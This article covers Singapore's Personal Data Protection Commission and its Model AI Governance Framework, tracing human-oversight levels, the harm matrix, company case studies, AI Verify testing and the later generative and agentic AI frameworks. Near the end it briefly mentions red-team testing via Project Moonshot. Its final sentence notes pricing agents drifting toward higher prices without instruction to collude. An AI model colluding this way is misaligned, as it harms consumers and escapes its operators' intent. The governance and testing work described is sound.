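# Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission and the Model AI Governance Framework

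## The commission and how it came to write rules for AI

The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's data protection regulator, administers and enforces the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA), which governs how private organisations collect, use and disclose personal data. Since 2018 it has also helped to write Singapore's policy on artificial intelligence. In January 2019 it released the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), a guide for organisations that use AI in decisions about people, and a year later it released a second edition. The guide is voluntary, but organisations must still comply with the PDPA when they use personal data in AI systems. Singapore's later work on AI, including the AI Verify testing toolkit and the frameworks for generative AI and AI agents, followed from the Model Framework.

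### A regulator inside a development agency

The commission dates from 2 January 2013, according to the PDPC's *About Us* page. The part of the law that covers the commission took effect that day, according to the official text, Singapore Statutes Online's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (2012). The main duties on organisations took effect on 2 July 2014, so companies had eighteen months to prepare.

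In January 2016 the government decided to move the commission into a larger agency. Yaacob Ibrahim, then Minister for Communications and Information, was merging the telecommunications and media authorities into what became the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The IMDA's *A brave new world of infocomm media convergence* (2016) reports that he wanted "a converged regulator and promoter". He said the commission's work within it would safeguard public confidence as companies drew increasing competitive advantage from their data. A law-firm note in Conventus Law (2016) gives the reason for the move as "better policy synergy". The IMDA formally began on 1 October 2016.

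Section 5 of the PDPA designates the IMDA as the PDPC, so the two are now legally one body. Section 8, as reprinted in LawPlayer's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (2012), allows the commission to choose a commissioner only from public officers and the IMDA's employees. But the same section also gives the commissioner some insulation from the IMDA. Once the IMDA delegates a power to the commissioner, the commissioner must exercise it in his or her own name, and the IMDA may not exercise it while the delegation lasts.

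The IMDA's founding statute, as quoted by Legal Wires, begins its list of the agency's functions with the efficiency, competitiveness and development of the information, communications and media industry, and puts the regulation of telecommunications and media services further down. The officials who write guidance on AI also run programmes to get businesses to adopt it, so they are well placed to hear what companies are building and which rules confuse them. But an agency with a duty to grow an industry has a standing reason to prefer rules the industry likes. When such an agency chooses a voluntary guide over a binding one, an outsider cannot easily tell whether it did so for the sake of protection or promotion. This incentive is not evidence that the IMDA has bent any particular decision.

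The PDPC's independence has had one outside check of a sort. The application form of the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), the international association of data protection authorities, has a section on "Autonomy and Independence". The Assembly's *Accreditation Resolution* (2025) admitted the PDPC as a member on 19 September 2025. A footnote in the resolution records concerns that members raised at the same meeting about the independence of the Saudi applicant, but there is no such footnote for Singapore. However, accreditation concerns data protection and doesn't settle whether a body that promotes AI should write the rules for it.

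### What the Act requires, and of whom

Section 3 of the PDPA sets out both people's right to protect the data that identifies them and organisations' need to use such data for purposes that a reasonable person would find appropriate. Four of the resulting duties matter most for AI. An organisation must normally have a person's consent before it collects, uses or discloses that person's data, though the exceptions are important for AI. It must notify the person of its purposes. It must keep to purposes that are reasonable in the circumstances, whatever the person agreed to. It is also accountable for the data it holds, so it must appoint someone to oversee compliance and have policies and practices it can show to the regulator.

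In *From compliance to accountability*, Yaacob (2017) told an audience of data protection officers about a case that shows the difference between consent and purpose. A company had its customers' broad consent to disclose their bank account details while processing insurance claims. It passed those details to a healthcare institution that did not need payment information. The consent clause allowed this, but the PDPC still limited the disclosures to what the task required.

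Yaacob's larger point was that consent was becoming less effective as a safeguard. Most people click through privacy notices without reading them. He recalled a British games retailer that, as an April Fools' joke, had customers surrender their souls as a condition of sale unless they opted out. Almost nine in ten did not opt out. The commission also could not catch every breach. He wanted to move companies "from compliance to accountability", with impact assessments, management programmes and a certification mark for good practice. A year later the PDPC took much the same approach to AI.

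Section 4 of the Act exempts public agencies, including ministries, tribunals and specified statutory bodies, from these duties, so the PDPA's data protection rules do not apply to a ministry's AI system. In February 2019, the opposition member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked whether serious public-sector breaches were a reason to end the exemption. The Ministry of Communications and Information, or MCI (2019), replied that agencies already had their own rules, including internal manuals dating from 2001, mandatory audits and a 2018 statute that made it a crime for public servants to misuse data. The ministry also argued that agencies need to share data with one another to serve citizens, while each company is responsible for its own data.

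### The discussion paper of June 2018

On 5 June 2018 the IMDA announced three linked projects in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018): an advisory council, a university research programme and a discussion paper from the PDPC. Their stated purpose was to support Singapore "as a hub for AI development and innovation" while keeping consumers' confidence.

The third item, the PDPC's *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018), is about fifteen pages long and already contains much of the later Model Framework. It starts from two principles: decisions involving AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric, which the PDPC took to include avoiding foreseeable harm to individuals. The commission then proposed a four-stage framework based on these principles.

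An organisation would first set its objectives. It should be able to explain how its AI works or, where it cannot (the PDPC's example was neural networks), at least verify that the system performs as expected within set limits. It should also know where its data came from and check it for bias. The second stage covered internal arrangements: clear responsibility, risk assessments, periodic reviews, and records detailed enough to reconstruct a decision, which could go as far as a "black box recorder" for all input data. In the next stage, which covered dealings with customers, companies should consider disclosing their use of AI, explaining decisions, and offering a channel for feedback and a way to request a review. They should also consider letting people opt out, although the PDPC conceded that this might be inefficient, technically infeasible or commercially unattractive.

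At the last stage, the organisation would decide how much to leave to the machine, using one of three models the PDPC offered. With a human in the loop, the system suggests options and a person makes the final decision. With a human over the loop, in the paper's version, a person makes a choice and the system suggests how to carry it out, as when a driver enters a destination and the navigation system proposes routes. With a human out of the loop, the system acts on its own within preset limits. The organisation would choose a model by rating the probability and severity of harm to the customer on a grid.

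In the PDPC's worked example, an organisation that rates both the probability and severity of harm as high may well decide to keep a human in the loop. The PDPC added that the organisation might then see no need to tell customers much about its internal processes, because the decision is not automated. This is a weakness, because an employee who approves nearly everything the system suggests protects customers very little, and customers would most want to know about those processes when harm is both likely and severe.

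The commission described all this as preliminary. It wanted governance to be technology-neutral and "light-touch", so that premature rules would not distort the technology. It hoped that trade associations and professional bodies would turn the framework into voluntary codes, and it left legal liability aside. The acknowledgements list thirteen public-sector bodies, including the central bank and the ministry of health. Those listed from outside government are a doctor, two associations and six technology companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon Web Services, with no consumer group among them.

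### Why the data regulator took the lead

The commission explained in the discussion paper that companies would probably use AI in systems that process personal data, because Singapore's economy runs largely on services. A framework for AI would therefore also affect data protection.

Tan Kiat How, the commissioner at the time, gave a fuller account seven weeks later in *Keynote Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Commissioner of PDPC* (Tan, 2018). He argued that strict data protection law could stifle innovation, but that silence from the data protection authority could also slow the adoption of AI, because the public would not trust AI. He said Singapore believed in "a viable middle ground". Businesses had only begun to explore AI and needed room to do so, while consumers had concerns that the commission could not ignore.

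Yeong Zee Kin, then deputy commissioner, said in an interview of about 2020 with the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS) that governance had to be voluntary for now because industry had not worked with AI long enough for best practices to form. Where binding rules were necessary, he said, they should ideally be specific to a sector, since the same image-recognition model is harmless in an online shop but may be dangerous in a self-driving car. On this view, the national framework only has to provide a common baseline. Slides that Yeong presented to the ASEAN Law Association (2019) describe a roundtable for this purpose, where sector regulators and public agencies would agree on common principles and coordinate regulation "where necessary".

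These reasons explain why the PDPC got involved and why it chose guidance, but they do less to explain why the job did not go to a new AI body. Tan did not discuss that option in his speech, and the discussion paper does not mention it. The most likely explanation is that the IMDA already had a data regulator in regular contact with companies, and that regulator had been teaching them accountability as a method since 2017.

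### From the paper to Davos

The minister named the full Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data on 30 August 2018. V.K. Rajah, a former Attorney-General, chaired the eleven-member council. IMDA's *Composition of the Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists executives from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, the bank DBS and the state investor Temasek. Eight of the eleven members came from companies or investment firms. The IMDA said that the council also included advocates of social and consumer interests, though the document lists no member under a consumer organisation. The council was to advise the IMDA, help it consult businesses and consumers, and help the government produce ethics standards and codes for voluntary adoption, but it had no power to make rules.

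Singapore Management University's School of Law received the five-year research programme. Tan described the centre that would house it as independent, although Yeong's 2019 slides show the IMDA on an executive committee with the university and two national research bodies. The centre, which became the Centre for AI and Data Governance, was to study legal and policy problems before they reached the courts. Yeong told KAS that he wanted to understand how existing law, such as product liability and tort, applies to AI before anyone wrote new legislation.

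The council first met on 30 November 2018, according to the date of IMDA's *Inaugural meeting of the Advisory Council*. Less than eight weeks later, on 23 January 2019, Singapore released the first edition of the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The council's eleven members had little time to shape the document. In the foreword, the minister S. Iswaran lent this some support when he wrote that the PDPC had adapted the framework from its June paper. The framework kept the paper's two principles and its grid of harms. It still left out liability, which the commission suggested the university centre could explore.

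Iswaran said the framework was meant to provide a common approach with consistent definitions, which would give industry more certainty and promote the adoption of AI while still meeting "regulatory imperatives". He also called it Singapore's attempt to contribute to the global discussion on AI ethics, an aim that fits the choice of Davos. The PDPC put this first edition forward for consultation. The second edition, the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), followed at the next Davos meeting, on 21 January 2020.

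### The officials and the national strategies

Accounts differ on who led the work on the Model Framework. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' biography *Yeong Zee Kin* says Yeong "spearheaded" it, while the association's news item *Personal Data Protection Commission announces new leader* says Tan led it. Both can be right, because Tan headed the IMDA and the commission, and Yeong worked under him as head of the IMDA's Data Innovation and Protection Group. Yeong's job combined AI governance, promoting AI to industry and, as deputy commissioner, enforcing the PDPA. He also sat on the expert group that developed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and observed the European Commission's equivalent group. Iswaran's foreword to the second edition credits feedback from both groups. Yeong now heads the Singapore Academy of Law.

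The first National AI Strategy came out later in 2019, after the Model Framework. The strategy aimed to make Singapore a leader in deploying AI by 2030. Yeong's (2021) slides, *Regulators' Perspectives on AI, Technology and Personal Data Protection*, show national projects in fields such as healthcare and transport, with a set of "enablers" to support them. The Model Framework came under one enabler, a "progressive & trusted environment". Iswaran called the framework's role in the strategy critical.

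National AI Strategy 2.0 followed in 2023, when the framework was more than four years old. Ferenczy (2025), in *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore*, treats the framework as groundwork from 2018 and 2019 rather than as a product of either strategy. The newer strategy's influence is more visible in how the commission now sees its job.

Tan's successor, Lew Chuen Hong, also led both the IMDA and the commission, and pushed through amendments to the PDPA that made it easier to use data for innovation. Ng Cher Pong was commissioner in early 2026. The PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026) records that Wong took over on 1 April 2026. She had been deputy commissioner since July 2023, and she remains the IMDA's assistant chief executive for data innovation and protection, overseeing national policy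 on data and AI governance. The same person is thus still both regulator and promoter, though Wong ranks one level lower in the IMDA than Tan and Lew did.

Whereas Tan had looked for a middle ground between protection and innovation, Wong thinks the two go together. She told Galvez (2026), in *Singapore's AI ambitions are reshaping role of its privacy regulator*, "I don't really see it as needing to balance". In practice, her staff review the engineering of some AI products before launch, down to details such as how a company scrambles its identifiers. Galvez doubts that other countries can easily copy the model, since many privacy regulators lack the technical expertise for such work and some have no mandate to do it.

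## What the Model Framework asks organisations to do

The Model Framework is based on the two principles in the 2018 discussion paper: AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric. The PDPC concedes that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible. An annex lists twelve principles from other bodies for reference. The rest of the document turns some of these into business practices and does not try to create new ethical principles. The practices cover four areas: internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations, and communication with stakeholders.

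The guide is for organisations that deploy AI at scale. It isn't meant for a company whose supplier adds AI to an ordinary software package through an update. It also doesn't cover legal liability, intellectual property, the effects of AI on jobs and competition, or catastrophic failure after a cyber-attack. The guide is voluntary, but the legal blog Data Protection Report advises companies that deploy AI at scale to apply it, because doing so helps them show that they handle personal data accountably under the PDPA.

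The second edition is about twenty pages longer than the first and contains more measures, but its wording is softer. In 2019 the PDPC wrote that organisations "should" tell people whether their products use AI, develop a policy on explanations and test their user interfaces, whereas in 2020 it "encouraged" them to do all three.

### Internal governance

Most of the advice on internal governance is ordinary corporate management applied to AI. A company should decide who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, from the choice of training data to the handling of complaints, and give those people training and resources. It can use existing structures, such as its risk management process for AI risks and a review board for ethical questions. Staff who work directly with a model may need to learn how to interpret its output and detect bias in data. Sales and customer service staff need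 to know enough to recognise a problem and alert an expert.

The payments company Mastercard, one of the PDPC's examples, gives each proposed AI project a risk score based partly on the data involved and the effect on individuals. High-risk projects go to a council that includes the chief data, privacy and information security officers, while low-risk projects go straight to development. This saves the council's time, but it also means the council never sees a dangerous project that someone has scored as low-risk.

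### Choosing the degree of human oversight

Under the Model Framework, a company should state its commercial objectives for a system and weigh them against the risks before deploying it. If the plan conflicts with the company's own values, the PDPC asks it to depart from them consciously and record the reasons, but does not tell it to stop. The company then chooses among the same three degrees of oversight as in the 2018 paper.

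With a human in the loop, a person has to approve each decision, as when a doctor uses AI to list possible diagnoses. The system has to give the doctor enough information to decide, such as the factors it used and their weights. With a human out of the loop, nobody can override the system, as with product recommendations in an online shop.

With a human over the loop, a person supervises the system and can take control when something unexpected happens, such as a model failure. Unlike the other two definitions, this one changed considerably after the 2018 paper. In the PDPC's first edition, a person could adjust the system's parameters while it ran, and the second edition introduced the supervisory role. The example remained a navigation system throughout. It fits the final definition poorly, because a driver who picks one of several suggested routes is approving a recommendation, which is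 closer to being in the loop.

To choose among the three levels of human involvement, the company uses the framework's harm matrix, a grid of four boxes that combine low or high probability of harm with low or high severity. The matrix covers harm to the individual whom the decision concerns, and the second edition added harm to organisations.

The PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants to recommend food products automatically, based on customers' browsing and purchases. It defines the harm as a recommendation that doesn't meet the customer's perceived needs. The severity is low because the customer decides whether to buy. The probability may be high or low, depending on how good the system is, but it makes no difference when the severity is this low. The shop can leave humans out of the loop and review that choice regularly.

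In the first edition, the PDPC also pointed out that such a system might keep promoting sugary drinks to certain people, and that a shop should consider adjusting it because of concerns about diabetes. The second edition drops this example and says only that the shop should reassess the harm as norms and values change. The example was useful because it showed how a harm that is trivial in one recommendation can become serious over hundreds of them, which a company will miss if it rates each decision separately.

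Since 2020, companies may also consider factors outside the matrix. The PDPC lists the nature of the harm (physical or intangible), whether the harm is reversible, whether the affected person can obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful.

Grab, a Singapore-based company whose services include ride-hailing, left humans out of the loop mainly because it was not feasible for people to review each decision. Its system matches drivers with passengers, taking into account such things as the trips a driver prefers and where the driver likes to start and end the day. The system makes over 5,000 matches a minute. If a person needed, say, ten seconds to review each one, about 830 people would have to be reviewing at any moment, before counting breaks and shifts. Grab also judged that a poor match often causes little or no harm to life. It continuously reviews the model's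 performance.

There are too many trips for a person to approve each one, but a person over the loop could still watch for odd patterns and step in. The judgement about harm also depends on which harms Grab counted. A driver who consistently received worse trips would lose income, but that would fall far short of "harm to life".

Suade Labs, which sells software that helps banks with regulatory reporting, uses two degrees of oversight for one product. A human stays in the loop to interpret the results, because this takes expert knowledge and a wrong recommendation could put a client in breach of regulation. For tuning the model, Suade keeps a human over the loop. The model is normally set to favour false alarms over missed problems, but some clients want the opposite, and a person can adjust it for them. The example shows that a company can choose different levels of oversight for different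 parts of one system, which the matrix might not make clear.

The matrix has no thresholds, so a company can't tell from it how likely "high probability" is. Each organisation also defines harm for itself because, as the PDPC reasonably points out, a hospital's concerns about a wrong diagnosis differ from a clothing shop's about a wrong recommendation. The PDPC fills in only one grid, for the online shop, where it assigns an oversight level to the low-severity side and leaves the high-severity side blank.

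The PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*, a collection of company examples, partly fills this gap. A graphic at the front places the three degrees on a line from low to high harm, with out of the loop for recommendation engines, over the loop for navigation, and in the loop for medical diagnosis. But the line combines probability and severity in one scale, so it doesn't help much in comparing rare, severe harm with frequent, minor harm.

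The severity of a possible harm can call for more human oversight than is feasible. The PDPC gives high-speed financial trading and driverless vehicles as examples where a human in the loop is unworkable, and mistakes in both can be very serious. It partly addresses this for safety-critical systems by saying that a person should be able to take control or, where that is not possible, the system should be able to shut down safely.

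A national guide for every sector could hardly have set a single numerical threshold, because an error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations would be intolerable in drug doses. Without one, two companies with the same system can fill in the matrix differently and both follow the framework. An outsider can check whether a company filled it in and recorded its reasons, but can rarely use the matrix to show that the company chose wrongly.

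### Data, models and audits

The guidance on operations begins with data. Organisations should know where their data came from and how it has changed since, check its quality, and use separate datasets to train, test and validate a model. They should also check for biased data, such as a facial recognition dataset with only Asian faces for a system that will serve a more mixed population.

The document's most concrete test comes from the hiring company pymetrics. The company has a client's best employees play a set of games, builds a profile of their traits, and compares job applicants with that profile. Before deployment, each model must pass the "four-fifths rule" from United States employment practice, which requires the selection rate for a protected group to be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. If a model selects 50 of 100 men, it must select at least 40 of 100 women.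 After deployment, the company tests the model again on real applicants.

Unlike the harm matrix, a rule like this is precise, because anyone with the numbers can check whether a model passes. The test is still limited. The model in this example passes despite a gap of ten percentage points between men and women, and the rule does not show whether the traits of current top performers reliably predict who would do the job well.

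For the model itself, the second edition has seven measures. Robustness, reproducibility and auditability were new in 2020.

| Measure | What it means | How the second edition treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The organisation can explain how the model works and how it reaches a prediction | Essential |
| Repeatability | The model gives the same result in the same situation | Essential where the model is hard to explain |
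| Robustness | The model copes with errors and unexpected input | Essential |
| Regular tuning | Staff update the model as data and customer behaviour change | Essential |
| Traceability | Clear records cover the model's data, training and decisions | For specific features or situations |
| Reproducibility | An independent team can get the same results from the organisation's documentation | For specific features or situations |
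| Auditability | The system is ready for an assessment of its algorithms, data and design | For specific features or situations |

The PDPC accepts that even these "essential" measures may not be feasible or cost-effective for every algorithm. It suggests that a company first find the features with the greatest impact on stakeholders, and then choose the measures that would build the most trust. Trust is an odd criterion for the second step, because the measure that most reassures customers may not be the one that best protects them.

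Explanations do not have to be technical. A bank could tell an applicant, "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower", which is more useful to most people than a description of the model. Companies may withhold details that would expose confidential business information or help criminals avoid detection, as in fraud prevention.

A company that cannot explain its model can instead document its repeatability, meaning that the same case always gets the same answer. The PDPC acknowledges that this is not equivalent to an explanation, and a model can make the same mistake every time. The Model Framework also lists a more probing check, counterfactual fairness testing, in which the tester changes a sensitive attribute such as race or gender and sees whether the decision changes.

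In 2019 the PDPC named traceability, explainability and repeatability as the three main ways to make algorithms transparent. The second edition gives traceability less prominence, placing it among the more resource-intensive measures for selected uses, although an investigator would need its records to find out why a model made a particular prediction.

Annex B covers algorithm audits, which examine how the algorithms in a model actually operate. The PDPC envisages an audit only when it is necessary and a regulator has asked for it as part of a forensic investigation, or when a supplier is helping a customer answer such a request. The annex says those involved should first consider whether existing records are enough, whether the benefits justify the expense, and how to protect trade secrets. The PDPC adds that most individuals may not understand the resulting report. That is probably true,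 but a consumer group or a court could hire someone who would, and the annex gives neither a way to start an audit.

### Dealing with customers and suppliers

The last area, called "customer relationship management" in the first edition, became "stakeholder interaction and communication" in the second, which extended it to regulators, business partners and a company's own staff. The PDPC encourages companies to say when they use AI, how it affects decisions about consumers and whether those decisions are reversible. It also advises them to offer a channel for questions and corrections and to consider another for reviewing important decisions. A company that buys its AI may need to ask the supplier for the information these disclosures require.

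The PDPC suggests that organisations decide how much to explain by a "principle of equivalence", under which AI decisions should meet the same standard of disclosure as human ones. This protects customers only as well as the organisation's standard for human decisions did. If a lender never gave reasons when its staff refused a loan, the principle would not require it to give reasons when an AI system refuses one.

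In its guidance on the review channel, the first edition said that a customer could reasonably expect a human review of a fully automated decision with a material effect, but that a decision an employee had already checked was no different from one made without AI. The PDPC thereby treated any human check as sufficient, however cursory. The second edition improves the guide by omitting that reasoning, though it still recommends human review specifically for fully automated decisions.

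### The companion documents

Companies that want to apply the framework can start with the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), published as the World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020). It has 64 questions with suggested practices. Half of the questions concern operations, and only four concern human involvement.

One of those four questions is whether the organisation implemented "the appropriate level of human involvement" after assessing the impact of its system. The practices listed beside it are more specific than the framework. A company might keep a human in the loop where human judgement would significantly improve a decision, such as the price of a million-dollar commodity bid. It might leave humans out where a model makes thousands or millions of small decisions, such as when to restock shops. To keep a human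 over the loop, it could set a confidence threshold and have staff review any result below it.

The threshold is a practical idea that the matrix lacks. But the World Economic Forum also lists the company's appetite for risk, its customers' experience and its operating costs as factors in the choice, so a company can cite expense as a reason for less oversight. The guide has no scores or pass mark, and it warns organisations not to attempt every practice. It labels some questions "relevant only in limited scenarios", including those on traceability, auditability and letting customers opt out.

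The Compendium gives an example of the confidence threshold in use at DBS, a Singapore bank. DBS's conventional system for flagging possible money laundering produced many false alarms, so the bank built a model to sort the alerts. When the model is highly confident that an alert is false, nobody reviews it. Staff check alerts when confidence is low, and alerts with a high risk rating get a detailed review. DBS trained the model on about 8,000 alerts from one year, tested it on about 4,500 others, and then ran it alongside the old system for four months on about 4,600 more. The work took almost two years.

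DBS told the PDPC that it had considered the harm matrix and chosen to keep a human over the loop. But the model dismisses some alerts without a human taking part in the decision, so reviewers would not see an alert that it wrongly dismissed. DBS checks the model's performance every month, which should help, but the case study does not report how many suspicious transactions the model missed. HSBC was more cautious with personal loans. Its model scores each application, and a member of staff uses the score along with other information to approve or refuse it.

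Organisations also needed people who could apply the framework. In October 2020 the Singapore Computer Society, a professional association, launched the AI Ethics and Governance Body of Knowledge with government support. *Opening Speech by Minister S Iswaran* (2020) described it as a reference document for designing courses and certifying professionals, who would then advise businesses. Nanyang Technological University was to offer the first certificate based on it. The document covers problems such as how a telephone company's staff should explain to customers why an AI system gave some of them better vouchers than others (The Straits Times, 2020). A second version followed in August 2024, after the rise of generative AI, according to Privacy World's *Singapore Strengthens Her Commitment to Responsible AI* (2024).

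### Who has used it

The public evidence of uptake consists mainly of named examples. An official IMDA list names eight organisations featured in the framework's second edition and eight in the first volume of the Compendium, or fifteen in all because the drug company MSD appears in both. Iswaran also named Google, Microsoft, the national programme AI Singapore, the software company Taiger and the Australian city of Darwin, which applied the framework to a project analysing CCTV data. More than 60 organisations contributed to the ISAGO guide, but this does not show that they adopted it.

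These examples show that large companies and at least one foreign city found the framework usable, but not how many organisations follow it or how well. The companies describe their own practices, and *Volume 2* of the PDPC's Compendium says that the later ones "came forward" to share theirs. The second edition features eight companies, and the PDPC thanks all of them in its acknowledgements for their feedback on the framework. A company that had tried the framework and given up would be unlikely to volunteer.

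### Versions for finance and health care

The PDPC encouraged public agencies to adapt the Model Framework for their sectors, but warned that following the framework does not mean complying with a sector's own rules. The Ministry of Health issued separate guidelines on AI in health care in 2021.

Singapore's financial sector had its own AI principles before the first edition of the Model Framework came out. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, published principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) on 12 November 2018, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018). They address discrimination more directly than the Model Framework does. Under the first principle, reprinted in the ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, AI-driven decisions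 should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify those decisions. The second requires firms to justify any use of personal attributes as inputs.

MAS then led an industry consortium, Veritas, to develop ways for firms to check themselves against these principles. In February 2022 its 27 members published five white papers, including a checklist for software development and a method for assessing fairness (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies for responsible use of AI*, 2022). The first software toolkit, released the same month, covered only fairness. The law firm's later note, *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0*, reports that the second version added the other three principles and that the consortium had grown to 31 members. By then, seven financial institutions had built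 the method into their own governance, according to FinTech Global's *Singapore's MAS launches Veritas Toolkit 2.0 for responsible AI in FinTech*.

MAS has since gone further than the PDPC in telling firms what it expects. It drafted guidelines on managing AI risk, and an accompanying handbook explains how to apply them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls both non-binding but thinks they make MAS more likely to examine firms' AI governance during routine inspections. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists the guidelines as issued on 7 October 2026. According to that entry, the provisions on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on life cycle controls for AI systems a year later.

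## From written guidance to testing, and the frameworks that followed

Companies that say they use the Model Framework describe their own practices, and outsiders have had to take their word for it. In 2022 the IMDA and the PDPC offered a partial remedy, AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit for testing an AI system and documenting how a company manages it. Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced it at Davos on 25 May. According to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, voluntary self-assessment had been a start, but companies now needed to back their claims with evidence others could verify.

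AI Verify turns the Model Framework's advice into checks backed by evidence. For example, the Model Framework encourages companies to tell people how they use AI. Under the current version of AI Verify, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a company should design an in-house policy on communicating with consumers and provide the policy document as evidence. The pilot covered eight principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, robustness, fairness, accountability, and human agency and oversight. By June 2023, the addition of security, data governance, and inclusive growth and well-being had brought the total to eleven. Only explainability, robustness and fairness have technical tests, and the other eight principles rely on process checks alone.

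### One assessment from start to finish

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a sample assessment of a mock company whose model predicts whether loan applicants will default. As AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains, a company using the toolkit first chooses what its report should contain, which determines the tests to run. The company then loads the model as a file, along with a test dataset and some settings. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. It runs on the company's own computers, so the model and data stay there.

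The explainability test estimates how much each input contributes to the model's predictions, using SHAP, a common method. The mock model has eight inputs, including age, gender and race. The advice below the chart covers how much of this information to share with stakeholders, but not whether a lender should use race at all.

To test robustness, the toolkit alters the test data in ways meant to change the model's predictions, then compares accuracy before and after. Accuracy fell from 50% to 26%, and the report warns that the model may not be robust. The report does not comment on the initial 50%, which is no better than assigning applicants to the two classes at random.

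The fairness test requires the company to choose a sensitive attribute and the measures to apply to it. The mock company tested for gender but not for race. One of its measures was the false discovery rate, which is the share of people the model puts in a class who don't belong there. This rate differed between the two genders by four percentage points in one class and one point in the other. The company decides whether such gaps are acceptable.

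The company also answers 85 process checks with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", where a yes means it has documentary evidence. The mock company answered yes to 32, no to 29 and not applicable to 24. It answered no, without giving a reason, to a check that its data practices comply with relevant regulations or industry standards. The toolkit still produced a report, which lists the unmet checks with their possible consequences and some recommendations. Someone else would have to read the company's documents to judge whether they support its yes answers.

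The current framework has 106 checks, including fifteen on transparency (up from eight), seventeen on safety (up from nine) and six on fairness (down from ten).

### What a report does not certify

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that tests with the AI Verify toolkit have "no pass or fail" because the toolkit does not define ethical standards. Companies set their own benchmarks and check whether their systems perform as they claim. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches world’s first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) notes that a tested system may still have risks or biases.

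A company's engineers can learn a lot from such a report, and a business customer can insist on seeing all of it before signing a contract. A loan applicant, who lacks that bargaining power, benefits less. Because the testing is voluntary, a company can also withhold an embarrassing report.

In June 2023 the IMDA released the toolkit as open-source software and set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary, to develop it with industry. Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023) lists seven premier members who were to guide the foundation's direction: the IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI centre belonging to the state investor Temasek. The arrangement gives the foundation access to engineers whom a regulator would struggle to hire, but it also gives companies that sell AI a say in how Singapore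 tests it.

### Why generative AI needed different tests

The first version of AI Verify could test only supervised learning models, which learn from labelled examples to predict a category or a number. The foundation warned in its primer that this version could not test generative AI or large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots.

The toolkit's tests are poorly suited to language models, mostly because of how they were designed. To measure accuracy or a false discovery rate, the toolkit compares each prediction with a known right answer. A chatbot asked to summarise a contract can give many acceptable answers, and an unacceptable one may be wrong or offensive, or may leak someone's data. A chart of eight inputs doesn't help much either when the input is free text. Many companies also use a language model through a supplier's online service, so they have no model file to load.

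The foundation therefore built a separate tool, Project Moonshot, and launched it in May 2024. It puts sets of test questions to an application. AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a true-or-false question on whether nasi lemak, a coconut rice dish, is Indian. Moonshot also supports red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. In April 2025 the foundation brought Veritas, the financial sector's toolkit, into AI Verify, and in May it extended the process checks to generative AI.

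### The generative AI framework

When the AI Verify Foundation launched in June 2023, the IMDA and Aicadium published a discussion paper on generative AI. It described risks such as false answers, copyright disputes and large-scale disinformation, and proposed six areas for policy: accountability, data, model development and deployment, evaluation, safety research, and uses for the public good.

The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which the IMDA and the foundation published in May 2024, kept these six areas with some changes of name and added three. Its nine dimensions are:

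- **Accountability:** how developers, suppliers and companies that deploy a model share responsibility for it.
- **Data:** the quality of training data, and the use of personal and copyrighted material.
- **Trusted development and deployment:** good safety practice, and disclosure of it to users.
- **Incident reporting (new):** ways to report failures and learn from them.
- **Testing and assurance:** common standards and independent testers.
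- **Security (new):** protection against attacks specific to these models.
- **Content provenance (new):** marks or records that show when AI made something.
- **Safety and alignment research:** work on keeping models in line with human intentions.
- **AI for the public good:** access, public services, workers' skills and sustainability.

A bank could work through the 2020 Model Framework by itself, but the 2024 framework for generative AI includes measures that no single company can carry out, such as setting up a national system for reporting incidents or agreeing on a standard for watermarks. The 2024 framework is closer to a policy agenda for governments, developers and researchers, and companies had to wait for later documents for guidance on much of it.

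### The agentic AI framework

In its next framework, the IMDA returned to advising organisations directly, this time on AI agents. An AI agent is a system that plans several steps towards a goal and acts on its plan, for example by changing a customer database or making a payment. The IMDA released the framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as building on the 2020 Model Framework. Version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It adds coverage of risks from several agents working together, such as pricing agents drifting towards higher prices without any instruction to collude.

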